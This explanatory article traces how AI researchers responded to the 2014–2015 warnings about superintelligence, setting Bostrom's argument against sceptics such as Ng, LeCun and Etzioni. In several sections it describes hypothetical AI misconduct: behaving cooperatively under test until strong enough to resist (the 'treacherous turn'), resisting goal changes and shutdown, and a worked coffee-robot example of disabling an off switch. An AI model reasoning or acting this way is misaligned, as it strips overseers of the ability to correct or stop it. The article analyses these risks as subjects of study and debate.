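# How AI engineers and researchers received the AI risk warnings of 2014 and 2015

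## What the warnings said and the field they reached

In 2014 and 2015, four people who were not AI researchers warned a wide audience that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might one day escape human control or cause human extinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom did so in a book, and the physicist Stephen Hawking, the entrepreneur Elon Musk and Microsoft's co-founder Bill Gates did so in public statements. AI researchers and engineers at universities and companies responded in interviews, on web forums, at conferences and in surveys. Many prominent ones found the warnings implausible or thought they distracted from more pressing work. A minority agreed with the warnings, and a few of those had raised the matter years before Bostrom's book.

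### The warnings in order

On 27 January 2014 Google confirmed that it had agreed to buy DeepMind, a British AI start-up, for a reported $400 million to $500 million, according to the news agency AFP in *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014). DeepMind's founders had made the sale conditional on Google setting up an ethics board to look into the risks of AI. The blogger Scott Alexander later cited that condition in *AI Researchers On AI Risk* (2015) as evidence that some people who built AI took the danger seriously.

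Hawking wrote his first warning of 2014 with the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and one AI practitioner, Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who had co-written the field's standard textbook. The British newspaper The Independent printed the article on 1 May under a headline that named Hawking but not Russell, though a version was online by 22 April, when the blog post *We should take Skynet seriously* quoted it. In *Stephen Hawking: 'Transcendence Looks at the Implications of Artificial Intelligence'*, Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) used a Hollywood film then in cinemas as an occasion to discuss AI. They began with near-term risks, meaning harms from AI already in use or close to it, and named autonomous weapons and economic upheaval. They then turned to machines smarter than people, where "the long-term impact depends on whether it can be controlled at all". If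 an alien civilisation sent word that it would arrive in a few decades, they wrote, nobody would reply that we'd leave the lights on, yet this was roughly how humanity was treating AI.

Oxford University Press published Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in July. The book is dense but became a best-seller, as Khatchadourian noted in *The Doomsday Invention* (2015), a New Yorker profile of Bostrom. Musk helped its sales with two Twitter posts on 2 August 2014 (US time), in which he recommended the book, described AI as "potentially more dangerous than nukes", and hoped that humanity was not merely the "biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". Pasick (2014) reproduced the posts in *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*.

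Musk made his best-known remark on 24 October 2014 at an aerospace conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). When an audience member asked him about AI, he guessed that it was probably humanity's "biggest existential threat", as Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) reported. In the same answer he compared developing AI to "summoning the demon", a phrase that appeared in the headlines of Kedmey's *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'* (2014) and many other reports.

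On 2 December, a BBC interviewer asked Hawking about his new communication system. Engineers from the keyboard company SwiftKey had supplied its software, which learned how he thought and suggested his next word. Hawking praised such primitive AI but said full AI "could spell the end of the human race", because it would redesign itself ever faster while slow biological evolution held people back. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* also carried a reply from Rollo Carpenter, who had made the chatbot Cleverbot. Carpenter expected people to stay in charge "for a decently long time", but said nobody could know whether a machine beyond human intelligence would help us, sideline us or conceivably destroy us.

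Gates gave the last of these warnings on 28 January 2015, just after a conference in Puerto Rico had produced an open letter calling for research on making AI safe. He was taking questions from the public in an "ask me anything" (AMA) session on the discussion site Reddit (Engadget, *Bill Gates doesn't get why we're not worried about super intelligent AI*, 2015). A user asked how great a threat machine superintelligence would be and whether encryption could protect against it. According to the exchange printed in Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking in saying artificial intelligence is scary*, Gates did not address encryption. He said that machines would first do many jobs without being superintelligent, and that the worry would come "a few decades after that". He added that he did not understand "why some people are not concerned".

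Musk at MIT, Hawking on the BBC and Gates on Reddit were all answering questions, in a few sentences each. Most of the public encountered the idea through such short answers, so its framing (the speaker, the vocabulary, the examples and what the listener is supposed to do) drew more on demons and nuclear weapons than on the reasoning, which was in Bostrom's book.

### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* defines a superintelligence as an intellect that far outperforms people at thinking "in virtually all domains of interest". That is well beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual tasks a person can do, and in 2014 nobody had built anything close to either. The book's argument starts from a comparison with gorillas, which are stronger than people but whose fate depends on people, because people have cleverer brains.

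1. Machines can come to out-think humans, and more than one technical route could lead there.
2. The last stretch could be short. In the 1960s the statistician I. J. Good pointed out that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and could design one better still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". Bostrom has a second reason for expecting surprise: the brains of a village idiot and a scientific genius are almost identical, so a project that had crept up to the level of the first might be one step from passing the second.
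3. The first superintelligence could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead so large that no rival could stop it from shaping the future.
4. Its intelligence would not make its goals humane. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named this the orthogonality thesis: more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. A very capable system might want only to count the grains of sand on a beach, or to make paperclips, and goals like these would be easier to build in than human values.
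5. Whatever its final goal, it would probably adopt certain instrumental goals, things a system seeks because they help with almost anything else. A system with a goal that lies in the future has a reason to still exist in the future, even if it places no value on its own survival. It has a reason to stop people from altering its goal, since an altered system would no longer pursue it, and a reason to gather resources.
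6. A powerful system with value misalignment, a gap between the goal it pursues and what people want from it, would therefore tend to work against people without hating them. Unless its makers have solved the "control problem" beforehand, the default outcome is catastrophe.

The danger in these steps comes from an AI system competently pursuing a badly chosen goal, and none of them involves hatred, consciousness or a robot body.

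Engineers normally come to trust a system by testing it, but Bostrom argued that tests of a sufficiently intelligent system could mislead them. In an excerpt from the book that circulated as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, he imagined decades in which AI becomes safer as it becomes smarter, with driverless cars crashing less and drones hitting fewer bystanders. Researchers then test a general AI in a closed environment, find it cooperative, and release it. But a weak system has a reason to cooperate whatever its goal is, and loses that reason once it is strong. Bostrom called this change in behavior the "treacherous turn". The AI need not plan it far in advance. An AI with the goal of making its sponsor happy might give useful answers for years, until it became clever enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would achieve that goal better.

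Readers have differed on how strong the conclusion of *Superintelligence* is meant to be. A university reconstruction, *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, reads the book as claiming that catastrophe is "a plausible default outcome" of an intelligence explosion, which is itself only a serious possibility. A ten-year retrospective in Quillette (2024) sets out the reasoning in seven steps and calls doom the "very likely" default. It also makes a consequential mistake by defining "orthogonal" as "at variance with" human goals. Orthogonal means independent. Bostrom's thesis is that intelligence does not guarantee good goals, not that it produces bad ones, and he needs the other steps to conclude that there is danger. He also wrote that many of the book's points were "probably wrong", and that he did not know which.

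Bostrom had two more reasons to think the matter urgent, even without a date for superintelligence. The first was that working out how to control such a machine might take longer than building it. His book opens with a fable about sparrows who look for an owl egg so they can raise an owl as their protector, and who put off studying how to tame owls until they have found one. The second reason was the size of the stakes. An existential risk, a concept Bostrom introduced in 2002, is a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. He counted the people and digital minds who might otherwise live in the far future among the losses. Khatchadourian reports his calculation that, if a future of trillions of digital minds has a one per cent chance of happening, even an immeasurably small cut in the risk would outweigh saving a billion people alive today, and by a factor of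 a hundred billion. Readers who distrust such calculations can still accept the six steps, which do not depend on this one.

### A field used to disappointment

Practitioners heard these warnings after a long history of failed promises in their field. According to the field's founding proposal, written in 1955 for a workshop at Dartmouth College, a well-chosen group could make significant progress on language, abstraction and self-improving machines in one summer. Khatchadourian describes instead a series of programs that did well in the laboratory and were useless outside it. Picking up a ball took an overwhelming amount of computation. Funding and interest collapsed more than once, in what researchers call AI winters, and Bostrom himself records that "AI" was for a time an "unwanted epithet" among academics and their funders. Most researchers stopped trying to build a mind and worked on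 parts of the problem, such as vision or speech. Only a small community, the AGI builders, kept aiming directly at general intelligence.

The individual components of AI were hard enough to build. In 2015, AI systems could still barely guide a robot through opening a door. In a set of undated slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, the Cornell computer scientist Bart Selman recalls that researchers spent decades developing methods for reasoning and planning on the assumption that something else would "somehow" supply the machine with perception, and nothing did. Even Stanley, Stanford's celebrated driverless car of 2005, drove "blind".

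Then machine perception began to work, thanks to deep learning. Deep learning uses neural networks, loosely brain-inspired programs that pick out complex patterns in very large quantities of data. Its core ideas dated from the mid-1980s, but according to Selman they needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data. From about 2010 researchers had both, partly because video-game processors were cheap. On ImageNet, a standard test of recognising objects in photographs, people had an error rate of about 5 per cent, and by 2015 Google's network had reached 4.8 per cent. Selman stresses that the field had not predicted this, and many researchers had given up on neural networks.

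One forecast shows how fast the field was advancing. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio, a researcher at MIT, told an interviewer that describing the content of an image would be among the most intellectually challenging things for a machine to do. He thought it would take another cycle of basic research, lasting at least twenty years. A month later Google announced a network that wrote captions such as "Two pizzas sitting on top of a stove top". When Khatchadourian asked him about it, Poggio said the system only associated objects with words and did not understand what it saw. He then wondered aloud whether human intelligence might be the same thing, "in which case I am wrong".

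This single anecdote can't support a theory of expert error, but it is useful because Poggio worked in the field and the result left him unsure what he had been forecasting. Tom Mitchell, who held a chair in machine learning at Carnegie Mellon, had changed his view more. Twenty-five years earlier he had seen "gaping holes" in the field's knowledge of how to build intelligence. He no longer did, though he still saw no good design for putting the parts together. Practitioners in 2014 could thus form quite different ideas of how far off human-level AI was, depending on whether they looked at the robot and the door or at the captions.

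### The panel at Asilomar

The field had considered the question five years earlier, before any of these results. In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main professional body, convened a panel on the long-term future of AI, with Selman as co-chair. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni, who later became two of the most quoted critics of the warnings. Both had therefore already considered the question when they responded sceptically to a celebrity's remarks in 2015.

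The panel worked by email and telephone for several months and met at the end of February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had gathered in 1975 to discuss the hazards of recombinant DNA. Its three subgroups covered nearer-term challenges, ethics and law, and "pace, concerns, control", the last of which included the intelligence explosion. The chairs summarised the findings that August in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), reporting "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about any large-scale loss of control. They also played down the comparison with 1975, since the biologists had faced sudden and urgent developments, while AI scientists openly called their own progress "somewhat disappointing". The third subgroup wanted researchers to tell the public that radical outcomes were unlikely and to turn attention back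 to shorter-term problems.

The panel's members still agreed that research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable, and some wanted "intelligence explosion" properly defined so that people could study how likely one was. David McAllester, who led the long-term group, was uneasy with the majority's confidence. To say that "we are ninety-nine per cent certain that we are safe for fifty years", he told Khatchadourian, "feels like hubris to me".

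Selman later described the mood more bluntly than the report had: "This is interesting, but it's all academic—it's not going to happen." In his slides he adds that the warnings had come from outside AI and had struck the panel as too alarmist. He was right about where they came from. Through the 1990s and 2000s the people writing about superintelligence were mostly transhumanists, who hope technology will transform the human condition, and Bostrom had been one of the movement's organisers. He knew that this hurt the topic's standing. "Traditionally, this topic domain has been occupied by cranks," he told Khatchadourian, and he thought that serious academics had stayed away for fear of being taken for cranks themselves.

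Five years later, Selman saw a change of sentiment among "a good fraction" of AI researchers, which he attributed mainly to machine perception starting to work. If he is right, the captions and the vision benchmarks had shifted opinion before Musk or Hawking gave their warnings. But he was one of the researchers who had changed their minds, and he doesn't say how many others had.

### What kinds of record survive

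The same caution applies to nearly everything known about how practitioners responded. The argument took place mainly on blogs and in the popular press rather than in peer-reviewed journals, and Khatchadourian thought that both sides had reached the public "in caricature". Journalists also tend to interview people they already know. Alexander complained in 2015 that articles on what AI researchers thought kept quoting the same few sceptics, including Ng and Yann LeCun. He responded with a list of eminent researchers on the other side, compiled by looking for people who had made several strong statements about superintelligence or its risks. The list proves that such researchers existed, but not how common they were, and Alexander worried that competing lists would make the field look more divided than he believed it was.

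Short press reports also oversimplify people's views. The Week's *Bill Gates* contrasted Gates with Horvitz, who, in its paraphrase, had said days earlier that he "fundamentally" did not believe AI presented any great risks. Yet Horvitz had just set up a century-long programme at Stanford University, and *One-Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) lists criminal AI, threats to democracy and loss of control among the programme's topics. He doubted there would be a catastrophe but still wanted people to study the possibility, which the one-line contrast with Gates leaves out.

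Forums such as Reddit and Hacker News include engineers whom journalists would not have contacted. But they overrepresent people who enjoy arguing in public, and readers usually cannot check whether an anonymous commenter builds AI systems. Surveys come closest to reaching the majority who don't comment publicly. However, definitions of "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), the usual survey term for human-level AI, differ between surveys, and researchers who already take the idea seriously may be more likely to reply.

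Private opinion is the hardest to establish. Russell wrote around this time that senior people who had never shown any concern in public were "privately thinking" that the field needed to take the issue very seriously. He was well placed to know, but he named nobody and was himself the warnings' most prominent advocate within the field.

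## The objection that it was too early to work on the problem

Andrew Ng, Yann LeCun and Oren Etzioni, three sceptics whom journalists often quoted in 2015, said that machines able to match people were so far off that nobody could usefully work on the danger yet. They did not say that such machines would never exist. An engineer could therefore accept every step of Bostrom's argument and still think it was too early to act on it.

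### Overpopulation on Mars

Ng had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google before he moved to the Chinese search company Baidu. Early in 2015 a reporter from Fusion, a news site that later became Splinter, asked him about remarks like Musk's and Hawking's. He gave an answer that became famous, published in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. He said he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". Hundreds of years from now, he said, people might have settled Mars and be dying of pollution there, and someone might ask how he could fail to care, but working on that problem today was not productive.

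Ng's joke rested on a technical claim that there was no "realistic path" from the software he and his colleagues were shipping to anything dangerous. The reporter asked him to imagine forty more years of faster computers, and he replied that human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms and ideas". He cited machine translation as evidence. Systems that translated English into Chinese had processed nearly all the existing parallel text in the two languages, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, and they still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. People must therefore learn in some other way. This is a good reason to think that the methods of 2015 would not reach human level just by getting more data. But it doesn't show how long the missing methods would take to find, and the reporter noticed that Ng had not answered the question about forty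 years.

Ng also said he did not know "how to productively work on that". Engineers usually make a machine safe by finding out how a particular design fails, and here there was no design. Some readers on LessWrong, a forum where many people took the warnings seriously, thought this was his best point. In *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, a thread from March 2015 (UFAI stands for "unfriendly AI"), one commenter called Ng's statement accurate even for someone who had looked into the issue. Another complained that the public argument mixed up the questions of whether an AI's goals would be good, how soon it would arrive and whether it would resemble a Hollywood robot. The commenter added that none of these addressed Ng's objection that he did not see a fruitful open problem.

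His last point was that present problems deserved the effort more. He expected AI to displace workers faster than industrialisation had displaced farm labourers. In March 2016 he predicted that it would replace jobs within a couple of years, and he suggested a basic income or, as an easier sell in the United States, paying people to study (Higginbotham, 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*). He had no objection to committees on killer robots but did not want to sit on one. This is a reasonable way to choose one's own work, but it is weaker as advice to a whole field, because so much less money was going into safety than into building AI. Musk donated $10 million for safety research in 2015 (Conn, 2015, *The AI Wars*), while Russell told Khatchadourian that people were putting billions into the breakthroughs that would lead to human-level AI.

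The comparison with Mars also assumes, without giving a reason, that AI will progress slowly and visibly. Mars cannot become overcrowded until settlers have landed, built towns and had children. That would give people decades of notice, and the settlers could deal with crowding once they saw it. Bostrom argued that AI might give no such notice, because it could pass quickly from human-level to far greater intelligence. It might also behave well until it was strong enough to resist control, which he called the "treacherous turn".

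In December 2015 Ng compared worrying about AI risk to worrying about overpopulation on Alpha Centauri, having earlier used Mars. He was speaking in Montreal at a symposium on the social effects of machine learning, held during NIPS, one of the field's main conferences. Krakovna (2015), in *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning*, reports that his main argument was that even superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records) cannot predict anything five years ahead, so longer forecasts are useless. Murray Shanahan, a professor at Imperial College London, answered that complete uncertainty beyond five years means nobody can rule out general AI in twenty. Shanahan was right, and if nobody can see past five years, Ng also had no basis for his own estimate of "hundreds of years".

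### LeCun, Feigenbaum and Etzioni

LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, was more careful about the distant future. In February 2014, months before Bostrom's book appeared, he told Piatetsky (2014), in *Part 2 of the Interview with Yann LeCun*, that intelligent machines were "clearly a matter of time". A year later, Lee Gomes, interviewing him for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, asked why the Singularity, the idea of runaway technological progress, was so popular in Silicon Valley. LeCun replied, in a passage that Rough Type's *Brains, real and metaphorical* reprints, that the first part of a sigmoid looks a lot like an exponential. A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that climbs ever faster, then slows and levels off. He thought progress that seems explosive would probably run into some physical, economic or social limit. When Gomes pressed him on whether people would ever download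 their minds into computers, LeCun would not say never. He said that some things were worth worrying about today, while others were so far off that people could write science fiction about them.

LeCun's sigmoid argument is a fair reply to anyone who expects exponential growth to continue forever. It is weaker against Bostrom, whose argument requires only that machines get well past human ability. Progress could level off far above the human level, and LeCun gave no reason why it should level off below it.

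In Montreal, LeCun compared the road to general AI to a journey through mountains in fog, where travellers can see some of the peaks but don't know how many more lie behind them. Conn reports that he and Ng also brought up the likelihood of another AI winter. The mountain comparison fits the field's history of solving one problem only to find another behind it. But not knowing how many problems remain is a reason to distrust late dates as well as early ones. LeCun has continued to favour late dates, and Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026) reports that he still expects human-level AI to take "quite a while".

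Edward Feigenbaum, an emeritus professor at Stanford, told Khatchadourian that it was "ridiculous to talk about such things so early" because AI was "eons away". Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, agreed with Bostrom that the field would one day have to face deep philosophical questions. He had explored them decades earlier in a brief paper, but had decided that the problem was too remote to think about productively. He thought that nobody responsible would predict anything remotely like AI within five to ten years, but that most computer scientists would see no reason why it shouldn't happen within a million, so the argument was about the rate of progress. He accepted that he could be wrong but, as a scientist, he wanted to see evidence.

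Russell put the burden of proof on the other side. He told Khatchadourian that Bostrom and others had described problems that superintelligence might bring, and that as far as he knew nobody had proved those problems were not real. Neither Russell nor Etzioni could have supplied what the other asked for in 2015, because nobody can produce data on a machine that does not exist or prove that it would be harmless. Etzioni's demand makes sense for a scientist deciding what to believe, but less sense for someone deciding whether to take a precaution, as people do when they insure houses that have never burned.

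### Rutherford and Szilard

Russell's favourite answer to "not for a very long time" was a story from physics, which he told to AI researchers as a caution. Ernest Rutherford had shown that atoms held vast reserves of energy, but he believed that nobody could harness them. In September 1933 he said that anyone who expected power from transforming atoms was "talking moonshine". Leo Szilard read the remark in the papers the next day, went for a walk in irritation, and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. When he took the idea to Rutherford, Rutherford threw him out. Einstein was also sceptical, and compared splitting atoms at will to shooting birds in the dark in a country with few birds. Russell told Khatchadourian that human-level AI would need more breakthroughs, but that "those can happen overnight".

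Rutherford was the leading authority on his subject and was wrong within a day, so Russell's story does show that a new idea can quickly prove a confident expert wrong. It is weaker evidence of how much time people have once the idea arrives. Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 but did not demonstrate fission in uranium until March 1939, and the first bombs came in 1945, about twelve years after his insight. Russell also chose this example, and AI's own history includes an opposite one, in which experts were too optimistic. The organisers of the Dartmouth workshop had expected significant progress in a single summer.

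Rutherford dismissed the prospect altogether, whereas LeCun thought intelligent machines were coming and Etzioni allowed that he might be wrong about the pace. The Rutherford story counts much more strongly against Feigenbaum's estimate of "eons."

Russell's second comparison bears more directly on whether to start work on the problem. *AI Researchers On AI Risk* quotes a passage in which he wrote that nuclear fusion researchers treat containing the reaction as one of the main problems of their field, and he expected AI researchers to come to see control in the same way. Ng could have replied that fusion researchers, unlike AI researchers, know what they have to contain.

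### Did the two sides disagree about dates?

Scott Alexander thought the two sides disagreed less than they seemed to. In *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, he wrote in May 2015 that sceptics and believers differed over "when we should start preparing", not over when human-level AI would arrive. Both sides, as he read them, wanted a few bright people to begin preliminary work, and neither wanted panic or a ban on research. He pointed out that Bostrom expected human-level AI significantly later than the researchers who had answered Bostrom's survey. So did Luke Muehlhauser, the outgoing director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit that studied AI risk. Alexander also saw no general tendency for believers to give earlier dates in a collection of published predictions. Stuart Armstrong, who compiled the collection and worked on AI risk at Bostrom's institute,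 gave the latest date in it.

This evidence shows that people could worry about AI without thinking it was close. It is weaker on the sceptics, and Ng's words do not fit Alexander's description. Ng and Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta, who co-wrote the leading textbook on reinforcement learning, did disagree about dates. Ng spoke of "hundreds" and perhaps "thousands" of years, while Sutton told Khatchadourian there was a 25 per cent chance of AI by 2030 and a 10 per cent chance that it would never come.

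LeCun called an AI uprising very unlikely and very distant, without giving a date, but in a statement that Alexander quotes he said that people still needed to "design precautionary measures". He modelled these on the bioethics panels that existed before genetic engineering was widely used. He added that, as Yoshua Bengio had written, there was "quite a bit of time". Elsewhere he asked for less. According to a commenter in *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, LeCun said in a video that he wanted people to talk about the problem but not yet to act on it. In a later interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Yann LeCun*, he imagined hard-wiring rules into autonomous machines, like a doctor's oath, but said that such questions were not worth asking yet because the machines did not exist. LeCun backed an ethics panel, while Russell also wanted a technical research programme. Both count as preparing,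 so Alexander's summary made the two men sound closer than they were.

Ng also softened his position when someone asked him directly in Montreal. He said he was glad that others were studying the ethics of AI, though he did not want to spend his own time on it. Conn concluded that the speakers disagreed mainly about when safety research should start. Alexander reached a similar conclusion, but the two accounts are not fully independent. Conn was writing for the Future of Life Institute, which had run the Puerto Rico conference and was paying for safety research, and Alexander thanked people there and at MIRI for help with his post. Both organisations stood to gain if the field appeared to agree with them.

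A month after Montreal, on 11 and 12 January 2016, LeCun and his colleagues at New York University hosted researchers from universities and companies for two days of discussion, which Dhar, in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, calls intense. On the first day, the speakers disagreed a lot about how soon AI would advance. Tegmark (2016), in *The Future of AI*, reports that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind hoped for major progress within decades. Tom Dietterich, then president of the AAAI, spoke at length about the remaining obstacles, and Eric Horvitz warned that human-level AI might be quite far off because "we know so little about the magic of the human mind". Bart Selman said that quite a few researchers could foresee systems covering perhaps 90 per cent of human intelligence within a few decades. Shanahan described two common mistakes: thinking that general AI was a couple of years away,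 and thinking it so distant that nobody need give it much thought. Tegmark believed this view was close to a consensus, though he was a leading advocate of safety research. Shanahan blamed the media and the public for both mistakes, but Ng and Feigenbaum had said something very close to the second.

### Why the median date is the wrong number

Alexander's observation about Bostrom's late dates is still important. People who forecast usually give a median, the date by which they think arrival is as likely as not, and that date is of little help in deciding whether to start work now.

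Suppose that safety research takes twenty years and starts ten years from now, so that it finishes in thirty years. The delay does no harm if human-level AI arrives after that, but if it arrives sooner, the researchers will have lost years they needed. Whether to wait therefore depends on how likely human-level AI is to arrive within thirty years.

A forecaster who expects AI later can have more reason to start work today. According to David McAllester, whom *AI Researchers On AI Risk* quotes, John McCarthy, one of the organisers of the Dartmouth workshop, used to say that human-level AI was between five and five hundred years away. If a forecaster spreads the chance evenly over that range (which McCarthy did not do), the median is about 250 years off, well into Ng's "hundreds of years". Yet 25 of those 495 years fall within the next thirty, so the chance of arrival in time to matter is about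 5 per cent. A second forecaster, who is fairly sure that AI will come in about fifty years, expects it two centuries earlier but gives only a 1 per cent chance to the next thirty years, so she has one-fifth as much reason to start today.

Estimating the benefit requires two more guesses. Suppose human-level AI has a 10 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe if it arrives before anyone is ready, and starting work ten years earlier would remove one-fifth of that danger on average. For the first forecaster, the chance that not waiting would avert a catastrophe is 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.20, or about one in a thousand. For the second, it is one in five thousand. If the catastrophe were human extinction, either figure would justify paying a few dozen researchers, even without counting the future digital minds in Bostrom's calculation.

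Russell had once set an even lower standard. In *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014), a post from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), he says that the case needs only a convincing argument for a "more-than-infinitesimal possibility", not proof. That standard is too low to be useful, because overpopulation on Mars would also meet it. The case for starting work needs a probability large enough to use in an expected-value calculation, and 5 per cent is large enough.

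A sceptic can put the first number near zero only by being nearly certain that human-level AI will not come within thirty years. After the Asilomar panel, McAllester had called such certainty hubris, and Ng's own view of long-range forecasts is incompatible with it. A commenter in the LessWrong thread described MIRI's position similarly, saying that because the dates are uncertain, people should not be confident they have all the time they need.

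### Whether early work could be any use

Ng could accept the 5 per cent and still dispute the last number in the multiplication, the share of the danger that early research would remove. If research done decades ahead removes none of it, the product is zero whatever the dates are. Ng had objected that he did not know how to do such work productively.

Some of the best support for him came from people who took the risk seriously. In *How sure are we about this AI stuff*, a 2018 talk at a conference of effective altruists, the speaker asked what an Englishman in 1780 could have done to make industrialisation go well. He doubted that even someone who understood how important industrialisation would be could have done much that had a lasting and foreseeable effect on the world today. Work on an important problem is useful only if the outcome could go either way and a person can push it in a direction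 that lasts. McAllester expected the first general AI systems to be safe because they would not be very intelligent, and he thought they would make an excellent test bed for methods of keeping later systems friendly. If he was right, a year of work on those early systems might teach researchers more than ten years of theory beforehand. According to Conn, the speakers in Montreal also agreed that AI would become smarter gradually, not in one sudden event.

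Alexander thought this was the serious disagreement. Researchers who expected gradual progress could plan to deal with the problem when they reached it, while those who feared a "hard takeoff", in which events get out of control too quickly for anyone to respond, wanted the work done beforehand. Even with gradual progress, Bostrom's treacherous turn, if possible, would undermine McAllester's test bed.

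Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave Ng the most practical reply. He told the Montreal audience that AI safety was both "overblown and underemphasized", since the danger was less imminent than the media suggested but the research problems deserved more thought than they were getting. Krakovna lists the problems he proposed, which included keeping a system's goals stable, making it possible to interrupt a system, confining it in a closed environment, and turning thought experiments like those in *Superintelligence* into formal problems. Researchers could start on these without knowing the final design. Ng's doubt was reasonable, because nobody in 2015 could show that the results would carry over to much more capable machines. But that doubt was a better reason for a small programme than for none, and Ng had said he was glad someone else was studying the ethics.

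Russell later went further and argued that researchers already knew which design feature could make advanced AI dangerous. In IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, he traces the danger to the field's "standard model", in which people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine pursues it. He argues that people cannot specify that objective completely and correctly, and that social-media algorithms that learned to manipulate users for clicks already show the harm. If future machines share this feature, researchers can study the problem long before anyone builds a superintelligence. LeCun doubted that future machines would behave as the warnings supposed, and told the Montreal audience that he could think of no reason to build an instinct for self-preservation into them.

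## The objection that machines do not work that way

LeCun's claim that a machine has no urge to protect itself unless somebody builds one in did not depend on when advanced AI would arrive. Practitioners who argued this way meant to reject premises of Bostrom's argument, but some rejected claims he had never made, chiefly that machines would become conscious or malicious. Others understood him and still disagreed, because they expected engineers to decide what a machine is for or doubted that a machine could improve itself quickly.

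### Consciousness and malice

In the interview where he made his Mars comparison, Ng referred three times to AI turning evil. He agreed that computers were becoming more intelligent, citing speech recognition and self-driving cars, but he treated "sentience and consciousness" as a separate matter. He told Splinter that most people he talked to did not think the field was on a path to either.

Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the Roomba maker iRobot, made a similar case at greater length. He published his essay in November 2014, less than three weeks after Musk talked of summoning a demon, and the website Robohub reprinted it as *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014). Brooks told his readers to "relax" and called it a mistake to worry about "malevolent AI" arising in the next few hundred years. He wrote that a machine would need both intent and an understanding of human goals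 to be evil towards people, and that deep learning supplied neither.

Brooks's example was his own product, the Roomba, which he thought might have more volition than any other robot in the world. It comes out on schedule, avoids falling down stairs, and circles over a patch of floor when its acoustic sensor picks up dirt. But it treats a person like any other obstacle, and it has no concept of houses, let alone of cleaning one for somebody. Brooks repeated the point in a video quoted by The Robot Report, saying that no AI system had "any intentionality" and that all were "very narrow tools".

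All this may be true, and Bostrom could have agreed with it. He used "intelligence" to mean roughly the ability to work out how to achieve an end, and software can do that, and cause damage by doing it, without feeling anything. MIRI's Luke Muehlhauser gave an example in *Three misconceptions in Edge.org’s conversation on “The Myth of AI”* (2014). Automated trading algorithms had nearly bankrupted the firm Knight Capital faster than any human could react, though nobody thought they were hostile to it.

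Stuart Russell was as dismissive of evil robots as Brooks. In Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016), he called Hollywood's theory of "spontaneously evil machine consciousness" silly. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Dafoe and Russell (2016) blamed the media for spreading this idea. They said the risk came from deploying an optimisation process more intelligent than the people who specified its objectives.

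So the two sides did not really disagree about consciousness or malice. But Ng and Brooks had not invented the idea they were attacking. Musk had talked about a demon, which implies malice. Brooks wrote that he was answering a "spate of articles" and prominent people "who are in tech but not AI", and he never mentioned Bostrom.

### The robot that fetches coffee

Bostrom's argument does depend on instrumental goals. Steve Omohundro, a former computer science professor at Illinois, had described them before *Superintelligence* appeared. He returned to them in January 2015, when the website Edge.org asked nearly 200 public intellectuals what they thought about machines that think. His "rational drives" included avoiding being turned off, acquiring more computing power and money, and making copies of oneself. *What to think about machines that think* (Bensinger, 2015) collects excerpts from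 the 32 argumentative essays by computer scientists and software engineers.

Russell's magazine article gives the simplest example, a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the reasoning.

1. The robot scores 1 if the coffee arrives and 0 if it does not. Nothing else affects the score.
2. It chooses actions by predicting their results and taking the one with the highest expected score.
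3. Its picture of the world includes its own off switch and the people who might press it. If nobody interferes, it delivers the coffee 95 per cent of the time. There is a 10 per cent chance that somebody will switch it off on the way, so by setting out at once it can expect 0.90 × 0.95, or about 0.86.
4. It could first disable the switch, with a 1 per cent risk of breaking itself. It could then expect 0.99 × 0.95, or about 0.94.
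5. Since 0.94 is more than 0.86, it disables the switch.

The robot disables the switch because it cannot deliver coffee when it is off. Nobody has written any code about survival, and the robot is not afraid. The same thing happens at other values, as long as the risk in disabling the switch is smaller than the chance that somebody will use it.

Muehlhauser argued that other goals would lead to the same behavior. A machine that only calculates digits of pi, for example, would get further with every computer it could seize, and further still if people could not interrupt it. He also answered the writer Kevin Kelly, who could not see what a machine would gain by making its own program unalterable. If somebody wanted to reprogram the coffee robot to fetch tea, Muehlhauser replied, the robot would rate that plan by its current goal, and the plan would score zero because a tea-fetching robot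 brings no coffee. He allowed one exception, for a machine that trusts somebody else to improve it better than it could improve itself.

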